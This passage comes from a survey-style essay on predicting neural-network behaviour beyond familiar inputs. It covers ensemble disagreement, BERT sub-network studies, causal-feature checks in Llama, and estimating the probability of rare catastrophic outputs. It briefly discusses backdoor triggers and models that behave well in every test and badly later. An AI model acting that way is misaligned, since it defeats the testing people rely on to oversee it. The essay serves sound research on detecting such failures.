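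Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared similar models from several public families, mostly in pairs, and trained small models of their own. Their fitted curves for the public families imply that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the visible part by 24 to 37 per cent and the invisible part by 42 to 53 per cent. Disagreement therefore shrinks as models grow, but makes up a growing share of what is left. How quickly this share grows depends on the irreducible loss, which can only be estimated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this their most important limitation.

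Models disagreed more on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas, music notation and formal proofs than on ordinary text, in some cases several times more. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should behave this way. However, disagreement was also higher where the next token was hard to predict, so high disagreement can indicate either a difficult passage or an unfamiliar one.

In the larger public models, disagreement between members indicated where a model's reducible loss was high better than the entropy of a single model's prediction did. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated reducible loss from the gap between the model and a fixed reference model, usually a much larger one, so the estimate excluded mistakes that both models made.

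They also dispute the conclusion of Abe and colleagues, because their own curves imply that, beyond some size, an ensemble will have a lower loss than a single model with the same total number of parameters. This is mostly an extrapolation. Most of the ensembles they measured did worse than the single model, though some did better on the specialised data.

### Ensembles that share their training

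Pretraining several large language models is expensive, so researchers look for cheaper ensembles. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one small model part of the way and then continued it several times with the data in different orders. If the copies separated after a fraction s of the training, the share of disagreement they lost, compared with fully independent models, was about

0.857 × s^0.445

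Ensemble members that separate halfway through training lose about 63 per cent of the disagreement, and those that separate with a tenth of the training left lose about 82 per cent. The ensemble therefore misses much of the uncertainty that independent training runs would show.

An ensemble of low-rank adapters (LoRA) takes even less compute. Each member adds its own small correction BA to a weight matrix W of the same frozen model, where A and B are narrow matrices with few parameters. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) calculates mutual information for every token from such an ensemble, with adapters in place of dropout masks. In the experiments of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, pairs of adapters disagreed a quarter to a half as much as fully trained copies that had separated at the same point, five eighths of the way through training. By the formula above, pairs of adapters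 would therefore show roughly 8 to 15 per cent of the disagreement between independent models.

When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded the members of an ensemble for disagreeing, the members disagreed more, but each became less accurate, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble.

Tests of adapter methods on unfamiliar questions have given mixed results. *C-LoRA* (2025) samples adapters from a learned distribution that depends on the input, and reports that the model's confidence remains well calibrated as the questions become less familiar. Its average loss was 1.31 on chemistry questions and 1.42 on physics questions, compared with 1.45 and 1.58 for a deep ensemble. But if the questions have four options, as is usual in such tests, giving each option equal probability yields a loss of 1.39, which is lower than C-LoRA's loss on physics and the ensemble's loss on both subjects.

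*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) later compared its own method with C-LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results after training on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The last column gives the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Test questions | Accuracy | Calibration gap (percentage points) |
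|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 86.9% | 6.5 |
| Other science questions, easy set | 85.5% | 5.6 |
| Other science questions, hard set | 81.6% | 7.1 |
| Chemistry | 45.6% | 26.5 |
| Physics | 40.4% | 30.3 |

The confidence was reliable under a small shift, which hardly changed the model's accuracy, but not under a large one, when a warning would have been most useful.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

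Disagreement may reveal more about a collection of inputs than about a single input. In 2022, Baek and colleagues measured how often pairs of image classifiers gave the same answer on familiar images and on unfamiliar ones. When they plotted one percentage against the other, after a standard rescaling, the pairs often fell close to a straight line, and the models' accuracies, plotted the same way, fell close to nearly the same line. They called this pattern agreement-on-the-line.

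This lets researchers estimate accuracy on unfamiliar images without labels. Suppose pairs of models that agree on 90 per cent of familiar images agree on 70 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A model that is right on 90 per cent of familiar images should be right on about 70 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

The method needs a varied set of models, labelled familiar data and a large enough batch of inputs from the new source. Most importantly, the models' accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data must lie on a line. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy does not form a line, agreement usually doesn't either. This gives some protection against misuse, but it has not been proved to hold in general.

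According to a related theory, two networks disagree at a rate equal to their average error rate, provided that the ensemble's confidence is calibrated for every class. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested agreement on two sets of images where this condition clearly failed. The rank correlation between agreement and actual accuracy was still 0.926 for artistic renderings of everyday objects and 0.979 for microscope images of cells. Agreement can therefore help rank cases by accuracy without calibration, but these correlations don't show that the accuracy estimates themselves are correct.

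Shared errors can also make these estimates wrong. Two classifiers that choose between two classes and are each wrong 20 per cent of the time agree on 68 per cent of inputs if their errors are independent, and on every input if their errors are identical. If the models all make the same mistakes on a new kind of input, their agreement can rise while their accuracy falls. Even a correct estimate applies only to the batch as a whole. It can show that a classifier labels 70 per cent of unfamiliar photographs correctly, but not which photographs it gets wrong.

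## Do parts studied on familiar inputs predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones?

Researchers can use disagreement among sub-networks as a warning about an unfamiliar input only after running the sub-networks on it. To predict a model's behaviour before they have such inputs, they must rely on what its parts do on familiar data. They have tried selecting sub-networks, ablating components and looking for patterns in the activity of intact models, with widely varying success.

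### Twelve sub-networks of one model

*The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studies a BERT model fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. A model can do well on MNLI by answering yes when the sentences share many words. HANS, a dataset not used for fine-tuning, contains pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor" use the same words, but neither follows from the other.

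After fine-tuning, Bhaskar and colleagues froze the weights and searched for masks that removed half of the model's attention heads and MLP layers. They used gradient descent to adjust mask values between 0 and 1 so that the outputs stayed close to the full model's, then rounded each value to 0 or 1. They replaced the removed components with average activations. They ran the search 12 times with different random seeds. The search never removed an MLP layer, so the 12 sub-networks differ only in which of the 144 attention heads they keep.

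On MNLI, all 12 sub-networks had an accuracy within 3 per cent of the full model's, but on HANS they differed widely from the full model and from one another.

| Type of HANS pair | Full model | Sub-network 5 | Sub-network 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 86.7% | 19.5% | 41.4% |
| Second sentence taken from an "if" sentence | 33.0% | 50.2% | 18.0% |

A pair of the second type might be "If the artist slept, the actor ran" followed by "The actor ran". The least accurate of the 12 sub-networks scored 4.1 per cent on these pairs, and sub-network 5 was the most accurate. Each type has 1,000 pairs, so the standard error of these percentages is at most 1.6 points. The choice of test pairs therefore cannot explain the differences.

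Sub-network 5 was also more accurate than the full model on the "if" pairs and far less accurate on the swapped ones. Using it to predict the full model's accuracy would therefore give too high an estimate on the first set and too low an estimate on the second, and no simple correction would fix both. Someone who had found only one of these sub-networks and checked it only on MNLI would have had no reason to distrust it.

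Smaller sub-networks generalised worse. With 70 per cent of the components removed, the sub-networks still scored between 74 and 76 per cent on MNLI, compared with 83.3 per cent for the full model, but virtually all of them followed the shortcut on almost every type of HANS pair. Accuracy on HANS declined fairly smoothly as the search removed more heads, and no sub-network with more than 30 per cent removed generalised as well as the full model. One would expect this if the search first discards the heads that familiar data rarely require.

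Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models. Sub-networks of RoBERTa with half of the components removed scored between 84.1 and 85.8 per cent on MNLI but between 46.0 and 87.0 per cent on the swapped pairs, where the full model scored 99.4 per cent. Sub-networks of GPT-2 small also differed mainly on unfamiliar pairs, but smaller ones did not always generalise worse. On the "if" pairs, the GPT-2 sub-networks averaged 26.9 per cent accuracy with 40 per cent of components removed and 33.9 per cent with 60 per cent removed. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may also have learned shortcuts that favour the answer no.

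In a 2024 paper on "interpretability illusions", Dan Friedman and others simplified a transformer's internal representations rather than removing components. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, the paper documented cases in which the simplified model remained accurate on familiar data but generalised less well. An explanation based on such a model would look correct until someone tested it on different inputs.

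### A shared core of heads

One explanation for these results is that BERT contains separate sub-networks, some using the shortcut and others analysing the grammar, and that each search happens to find a different one. Researchers have used this idea of competing sub-networks to explain grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later generalises. If the same idea applied to BERT, predicting its behaviour would mainly require finding out which sub-network had come to determine its output.

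If the idea is right, sub-networks that generalise should share few components with those that do not. The smallest sub-network that matches the model's accuracy should also shrink when the model begins to generalise, because in grokking a compact general solution replaces a large one based on memorisation.

Neither prediction held for BERT. Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 sub-networks, 12 of which kept half of the components and 12 of which kept 30 per cent. Twelve random draws of 30 per cent of the heads would have fewer than 0.0001 heads in common on average. The nine heads also appeared in sub-networks of the model saved just before it began to generalise. As accuracy on HANS improved during training, the smallest sub-network that matched the full model on HANS grew, while the smallest that matched it on MNLI stayed about the same size.

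Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core. Four of these heads mostly attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other, which is a simple way to detect overlap. The researchers conclude that BERT first learns these simple features and then adds heads that use them to compute something more complex. This explains the results for attention heads well, but every sub-network kept all the MLP layers, so the researchers could have missed separate solutions inside those layers.

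Ablating heads in the full model supports the same explanation. Removing a head used for the shortcut usually lowered accuracy on pairs where the shortcut fails, though one might expect it to improve.

| Heads ablated | MNLI | Subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three core heads, including that one | 80.4% | 3.6% |

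Ablating head 0 in layer 4 lowers the score on MNLI by only 0.4 points, so the head appears almost dispensable there, but it lowers the score on the swapped pairs by 41.3 points. The heads that correct the shortcut apparently depend on head 0's output, so removing the shortcut disables the correction too.

How these effects combine also depends on the input. Ablating the three heads one at a time lowers accuracy on the swapped pairs by a total of 75.8 points, less than the 83.1 points lost when all three are ablated together. On the "if" pairs, the individual losses add up to 21.1 points, more than the joint loss of 12.9. Only two of the four types of pair listed by Bhaskar and colleagues fit their description of the joint effect as larger than the sum.

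### Why familiar inputs can hide what a component does

An ablation can have no effect on familiar inputs but a decisive effect on others, as an invented classifier shows. The classifier labels a string of brackets "valid" only if it passes two checks. Check E tests whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and check N tests whether the brackets are properly nested. Every familiar string either passes both checks, like "(())", or fails both, like "(((". The unfamiliar strings, such as ")(", pass E but fail N. Removing N therefore changes no answers on the familiar strings but makes the classifier label the unfamiliar ones "valid".

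| Checks kept | Accuracy on familiar strings | Accuracy on unfamiliar strings |
|---|---|---|
| E and N | 100% | 100% |
| N only | 100% | 100% |
| E only | 100% | 0% |

On familiar strings, removing either check changes nothing, because the other gives the same answer. Testing additional familiar strings would not reveal a difference, and a search for a small sub-network could keep either check. On unfamiliar strings, N alone determines whether the answer is right.

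Check N computes something useful on every string, but it is redundant on the familiar ones. Other components are inactive or nearly inactive on familiar inputs. The grass detector in the cat classifier is inactive on a photograph of a sofa, and the filters behind the backdoor that Shah and colleagues removed are nearly inactive on familiar inputs.

A component can also be active and important on familiar inputs while its meaning remains ambiguous. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation model trained on text in which the doctors are all men and no other men appear. If one neuron makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish, it may be responding to doctors or to men, and no experiment on this text can show which, because the two always occur together. The two interpretations give different predictions for a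 sentence about a female doctor.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a real model. Researchers had used chat conversations to identify a feature related to refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text.

### Two rules for the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on bracket strings with the same ambiguity. Every training string satisfied either both the counting rule and the nesting rule or neither. The transformers had one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in their starting weights, the order of the training data and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training.

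All 270 models classified at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Sixty-six models classified all of these strings as valid, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of them, close to the nesting rule, which would reject them all. Most of the others fell in between.

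Eighteen of the one-layer models followed a third rule that nobody had built into the data. They called an unfamiliar string valid if it began with an opening bracket. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from an early stage of training, and that the finished model suppresses it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. All 18 models were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused weights. Many one-layer models that ended up counting also seem to have gone through a similar stage. The researchers did not isolate the components responsible, so this remains a hypothesis.

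To test whether the models depended on their attention patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. On unfamiliar strings, it changed accuracy substantially, lowering it in some models and raising it in others. Across models, the two effects correlated at 0.24, so the effect on familiar strings accounted for about 6 per cent of the variance in the effect on unfamiliar ones.

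The correlation may be so low partly because accuracy on familiar strings barely changed, which left little variation to correlate. Changes in the models' probabilities might have been more informative. But researchers often measure accuracy, and anyone who did so here would have concluded that attention patterns hardly matter.

Li and colleagues propose that the models contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Other researchers have found similar self-repair in language models. Li and colleagues infer that an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

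### Forecasting a rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues had more success when they observed the intact models. In a string such as "())(()", the third bracket is a violation, because by then more brackets have closed than opened. Properly nested strings contain no violations. In some models, the researchers found heads that attended more to violations than to other positions, or the reverse, when the model produced its answer. They counted a head as hierarchical if it did so on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

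They then forecast that a model with at least one such head would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, the forecast was right for 96 per cent of the models that had such a head. It missed about a third of the models that followed the nesting rule, because those it missed had no head that met the criterion. The one-layer models never learned the nesting rule and had no hierarchical heads.

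Li and colleagues also compared this forecast with two others on models they had not used for fitting. One used general statistics of attention, such as how concentrated it was, and the other used only the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay). They scored each forecast by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule higher than a randomly chosen model that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

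| Basis of the forecast | Settings shared with the fitted models | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If a developer has already tested similar models, knowing how a new model was trained is more useful for predicting its behaviour than looking inside it. If the model was trained in a new way, its training settings are almost useless, but its attention patterns still provide some information. The evidence for this second case is more limited because it comes from six combinations of settings.

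An attention pattern can predict which rule a model follows without helping the model follow it. Some hierarchical heads consistently attend more to violations, and flattening their attention made models less likely to follow the nesting rule. Other heads, called sign-matching heads, attend to violations only if the whole string ends on one, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Models with these heads were also more likely to follow the nesting rule, but flattening the heads' attention made the models follow it more closely. Li and colleagues suspect that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

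This result depends on classifying the heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings switch to attending to violations on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to make both types of model less accurate on unfamiliar ones. The clearest examples of a pattern working against its rule therefore come from data that a forecaster would not yet have.

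A second experiment used 79 six-layer transformers that turn statements into questions. In familiar sentences, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main clause's auxiliary, so a model gets the right answer by moving either one to the front. In unfamiliar sentences, such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the two rules give different questions. Fifty-nine models had a head that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences, and 76 per cent of them preferred the main-clause rule on unfamiliar ones. Of all the models that preferred that rule, 85 per cent had such a head.

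These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models, or 67 per cent, preferred the main-clause rule. Finding the head therefore raises the probability that a model prefers this rule from 67 to 76 per cent, and not finding it lowers the probability to about 40 per cent, so the head is useful but far from decisive evidence. Ablating these heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so in this task the pattern does not noticeably help or hinder the rule.

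Both experiments required knowing in advance which two rules fit the training data, and having many models with known behaviour to show that the pattern was informative. A developer usually has one large model and no list of the rules it might have learned. Li and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and expect individual heads to be less informative in larger models.

### Checking causal features on a new input

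Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used larger models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and asked the narrower question of whether one can tell from a model's internal activity on a new input if its answer is correct. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model computes the same intermediate result it uses to solve familiar examples. It works as follows for indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task from the research on circuits.

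1. Describe a simple procedure for the task. Here, the model first works out whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening list, and then gives the other name.
2. Find where the model stores the intermediate result. The researchers look for a small set of directions in its activations such that copying their values from one familiar prompt to another changes the answer as the procedure predicts.
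3. Run the model on the new prompt and record the values along these directions.
4. Copy them into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
5. Count how often the answers change as the procedure predicts. The more often they do, the more likely the new answer is to be right.

For example, if the new prompt repeats the first name, the copied values should make the model predict the second name on a familiar prompt about John and Mary. If they do not, the model probably did not detect the repetition in the new prompt.

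The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to predict the intermediate result from the same activations, and treats low confidence from the classifier as a sign of error. This method takes less computation but was usually less accurate.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks: IOI, judging whether a price lay within a range, naming the country of a city, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. They then changed the prompts in ways that left the task the same but made the model less accurate, such as using Chinese names or a different currency symbol.

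They compared the methods with the model's confidence and with an ordinary probe, a classifier that learns to predict errors from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table shows the AUC for six of the ten kinds of unfamiliar prompt. For confidence, it gives the best of four versions.

| Change to the prompts | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
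| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| City prompts in Japanese | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| City examples from a single country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Misleading extra option in MMLU | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Reworded Harry Potter questions | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUC in eight of the ten cases. The advantage was large for names and prices, where researchers know the procedure well, but the difference for reworded Harry Potter questions was within the margin of error. On familiar MMLU questions, confidence was slightly better, with an AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.79. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of subjects in MMLU. The questions share only the multiple-choice format, so the procedure describes how the model selects an option but not how it works out the answer.

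The benefit of checking the intermediate result grew with the size of the shift. In the city task, Huang and colleagues changed which country the examples in the prompt came from. With Vietnamese cities, accuracy fell only from 90 to 89 per cent, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent. The AUC of the best confidence score fell to 0.74, but that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

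Huang and colleagues conclude that features with a causal role in the task are the most reliable predictors. Their results for prices suggest that how these features are used also matters. The ordinary probe's AUC fell from 0.96 on familiar prices to 0.63 after the currency changed. The same kind of probe, applied to the causal features, fell almost as far, from 0.96 to 0.69. Counterfactual simulation started lower, at 0.91, but fell only to 0.86. Even when applied to causal features, a probe learns whatever distinguishes right from wrong answers in the familiar data. The simulation tests whether the information in those features still has its expected effect.

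Huang and colleagues also found features in some early layers that had strong causal effects but did not predict whether the model's answer was correct. They suggest that the model computes these features easily even when its final answer is wrong. If so, checking a causal feature helps predict correctness only if the model tends to fail at computing that feature.

### Predicting in advance and checking afterwards

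The two studies used different interventions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about causal evidence. In the bracket models, ablations on familiar strings barely helped predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones, while in Llama the best predictors were features that researchers had identified by intervening on the model. Ablation tests whether a model still works without a component, and the result depends on what else could do the same job. Copying a value from one run to another leaves every component in place and tests what information the value carries. In the invented classifier, removing check N has no effect on familiar strings, but replacing its "pass" with a "fail" from another string changes the answer.

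Huang and colleagues also had access to the unfamiliar prompt. Their method needs the model's activations on that prompt and several further runs, so it can flag a doubtful answer after the model has processed the question but cannot predict in advance which questions the model will fail on. Li and colleagues make their forecasts in advance, but these only indicate which of two known rules a model probably follows.

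A stricter test would be to study one model on familiar inputs, predict a specific failure, and check whether it occurs. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 example in which Wes Gurnee and others inspected the attention patterns a language model uses in a counting task, proposed a specific way it could fail, and confirmed this with inputs that work like a visual illusion. This one success shows that such predictions can work, but not how often they do.

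### A contest on olympiad mathematics

Bhaskar and colleagues warn against applying their results to models with 7 billion parameters or more, which may learn to generalise differently. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in progress that tests prediction on such models. Contestants receive a mathematics problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions of the problem.

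The organisers use problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions, and write a short program that calculates the answer to each. They can then change the details, such as the side lengths of a triangle, and still know the right answer. If a model solves the original but fails on most of the altered versions, they classify its solution as not robust. They planned to use at least eight of the strongest models from an earlier mathematics competition, 150 problems for developing methods, and 30 hidden problems for the final test.

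The first results show that the task is hard. On a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, a probe of its internal activations predicted robustness correctly in 58 per cent of cases (±7.5 points), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69 per cent (±10 points). Štefánik and colleagues see both results as signs that the internal activity is informative, but the probe's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

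The contest also allows methods that use only the model's output probabilities, so a winning entry would not necessarily show that studying the model's parts helps. The organisers plan to publish the final results in December 2026, with separate figures for each model and each type of alteration.

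## How many samples would it take to find a rare behaviour?

The failures in the mathematics contest occur on most altered versions of a problem, so a few runs are enough to see them. A failure that occurs on one prompt in a million will probably not appear in testing, but may still happen many times once a model is widely used.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose that a behaviour has probability p on each input and that a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance of never seeing the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, the bound is

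p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 inputs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If users then submit ten million similar inputs, they could see as many as 3,000 failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take 3 billion inputs without a failure.

Measuring a rate takes more samples than bounding it. For a behaviour with probability p, the standard error of an estimate from n inputs is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p, so a standard error of 10 per cent of p requires about 100 occurrences. If the probability is one in a million, that takes about 100 million inputs.

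### Rare masks and missing triggers

The same arithmetic applies to masks. Suppose a behaviour appears only when 20 particular components are all kept. If each component is kept with probability 0.5, the chance that a mask keeps all 20 is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. It would take about 3.1 million masks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. This number depends heavily on the keep probability and on how many components the behaviour needs.

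| Keep probability | Masks needed for 20 components | Masks needed for 100 components |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 million | 3.8 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 24 | 113,000 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 505 |

A high keep probability can make some behaviours harder to find. Suppose a behaviour appears only when all 20 components that suppress it are missing. The chance that a random mask removes all 20 is again about one in a million at a keep probability of 0.5, but at 0.9 it is 0.1²⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. Random sampling would not find this combination at 0.9, though a deliberate search for damaging masks might.

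A behaviour that needs 20 components appears in a single run of the full network if the input triggers it, because the full network keeps every component. The difficulty is finding such an input. If one input in a million is a trigger, about 3 million random inputs will probably include one. If each input is also run with a random mask that keeps each component with probability 0.5, the chance per run falls to about one in 10¹², and the number of runs needed rises to about 3 trillion.

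If the test inputs never include the trigger, the chance of seeing the behaviour in any run is zero, however many masks are sampled. For example, running masked networks on photographs without the blue square would probably not have revealed the backdoor in Shah and colleagues' classifier. The exception is a behaviour that some components suppress until the trigger appears, because a mask that removes those components could reveal it.

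Even a simple trigger can be rare. If a text consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that it begins with one particular three-token phrase is 1 in 1.25 × 10¹⁴.

### Searching and extrapolating

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was a chosen token receiving the highest logit.

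The reference values for the true probabilities came from running about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind through each model. The test used 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs. If a token never appears in that many runs, the 3/n rule shows only that its probability is below about 1 in 22,000, which is true of every token in the test. The reference values are imprecise at the lower end, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

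Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose that a model fails whenever a prompt contains a word found in one prompt in a million. A tester can put the word in half of the prompts and count each failure as 0.000002 instead of 1. Half of the runs fail, so the average is 0.000001, the correct probability. One of Wu and Hilton's versions chooses each token separately, favouring tokens that seem, from their gradients, to raise the target's logit. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination.

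The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and calculates how often the gap should close. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activations just before the logits and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns n recorded activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion.

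Both importance sampling methods gave better estimates than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate. Choosing tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

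Importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton point out that finding them can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. If a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. But treating the output as random gives that output a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

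The weakness of extrapolation is that it assumes the two parts of an activation are independent. Suppose a rare output requires both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme on one input in 1,000. The probability of the output is one in a million if the parts are independent, one in 1,000 if they are always extreme on the same inputs, and zero if they are never extreme on the same input. The parts can be dependent in these ways even if they are uncorrelated.

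Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this assumption led mainly to overestimates for rare events, and that importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero. They also criticise Wu and Hilton's scoring because it adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice.

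Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into stages. It starts with ordinary activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates variations of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If each of nine stages keeps a tenth of the activations, the final event has a probability of one in a billion, although each stage only requires sampling events with a one-in-ten chance. The method generates the variations using a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on that fit.

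When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer overestimates.

### Matching sampling at equal cost

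Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a research group that hopes to calculate the probability of rare behaviours from a network's weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out the aim. Let M be a model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a detector that outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

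E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D

This average of zeros and ones is the probability of a catastrophe. The group aims to do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the output. An estimator matches sampling if its squared error is no larger than this and its running time is at most a constant multiple of the time N runs take.

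The estimator also receives an explanation of the network's structure. This explanation is adequate if the estimator can use it to make accurate estimates. Humans don't have to understand it, and it may be as long and unreadable as the network's list of weights. An explanation could just state the answer to a question, so the Alignment Research Center requires the same explanation to work, on average, for randomly chosen questions about the network.

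The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the average from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input, a rough calculation predicts an average output of 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2¹⁰⁰, practically zero, unless the explanation showed why the other outputs should also be 1. This seems perverse for an ordinary network, but the group worries about models that behave well in every test and badly later, for which the usual inference from tests would give the wrong answer.

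A calculation that uses a circuit's structure can be much more efficient than sampling. Suppose a circuit's output, 0 or 1, depends on only ten of its 100 input bits. Estimating the average output from 1,024 random inputs leaves a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. Someone who knows which bits matter can use the same number of runs to try every combination of them and get the exact average.

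The advantage can be far larger for rare events. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe, while estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about 3 million. The 3 million figure is somewhat optimistic, because with a million runs for each condition there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one condition never occurs, which makes the estimate zero. Using 300 million runs would make the estimate accurate to about 17 per cent, and is still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

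The Alignment Research Center conjectures that suitable explanations exist for all networks, and that an algorithm could build them during training using a similar amount of compute to the training itself. It expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained ones, because training gives them so much structure. The conjecture is hard to test as a whole because "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but researchers can test it on particular kinds of network.

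### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of individual untrained networks from their weights, without running them on any input. Each network is an MLP with n units in every layer and weights drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Its inputs are also Gaussian.

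The average output of a single ReLU is easy to calculate. If its two inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and their weights are 3 and 4, the weighted sum is Gaussian with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. The ReLU's average output is this standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating the average from 100 random input pairs would give a standard error of about 0.29.

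In the next layer, the inputs are no longer Gaussian or independent. Wu and colleagues therefore keep track of cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the units' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one.

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which all have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlations.
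2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
3. At each layer of ReLUs, approximate the function with polynomials and use them to estimate the cumulants of the outputs.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and report its means.

The weight scaling rule for dropout is a cruder calculation of the same kind, which passes on only an average.

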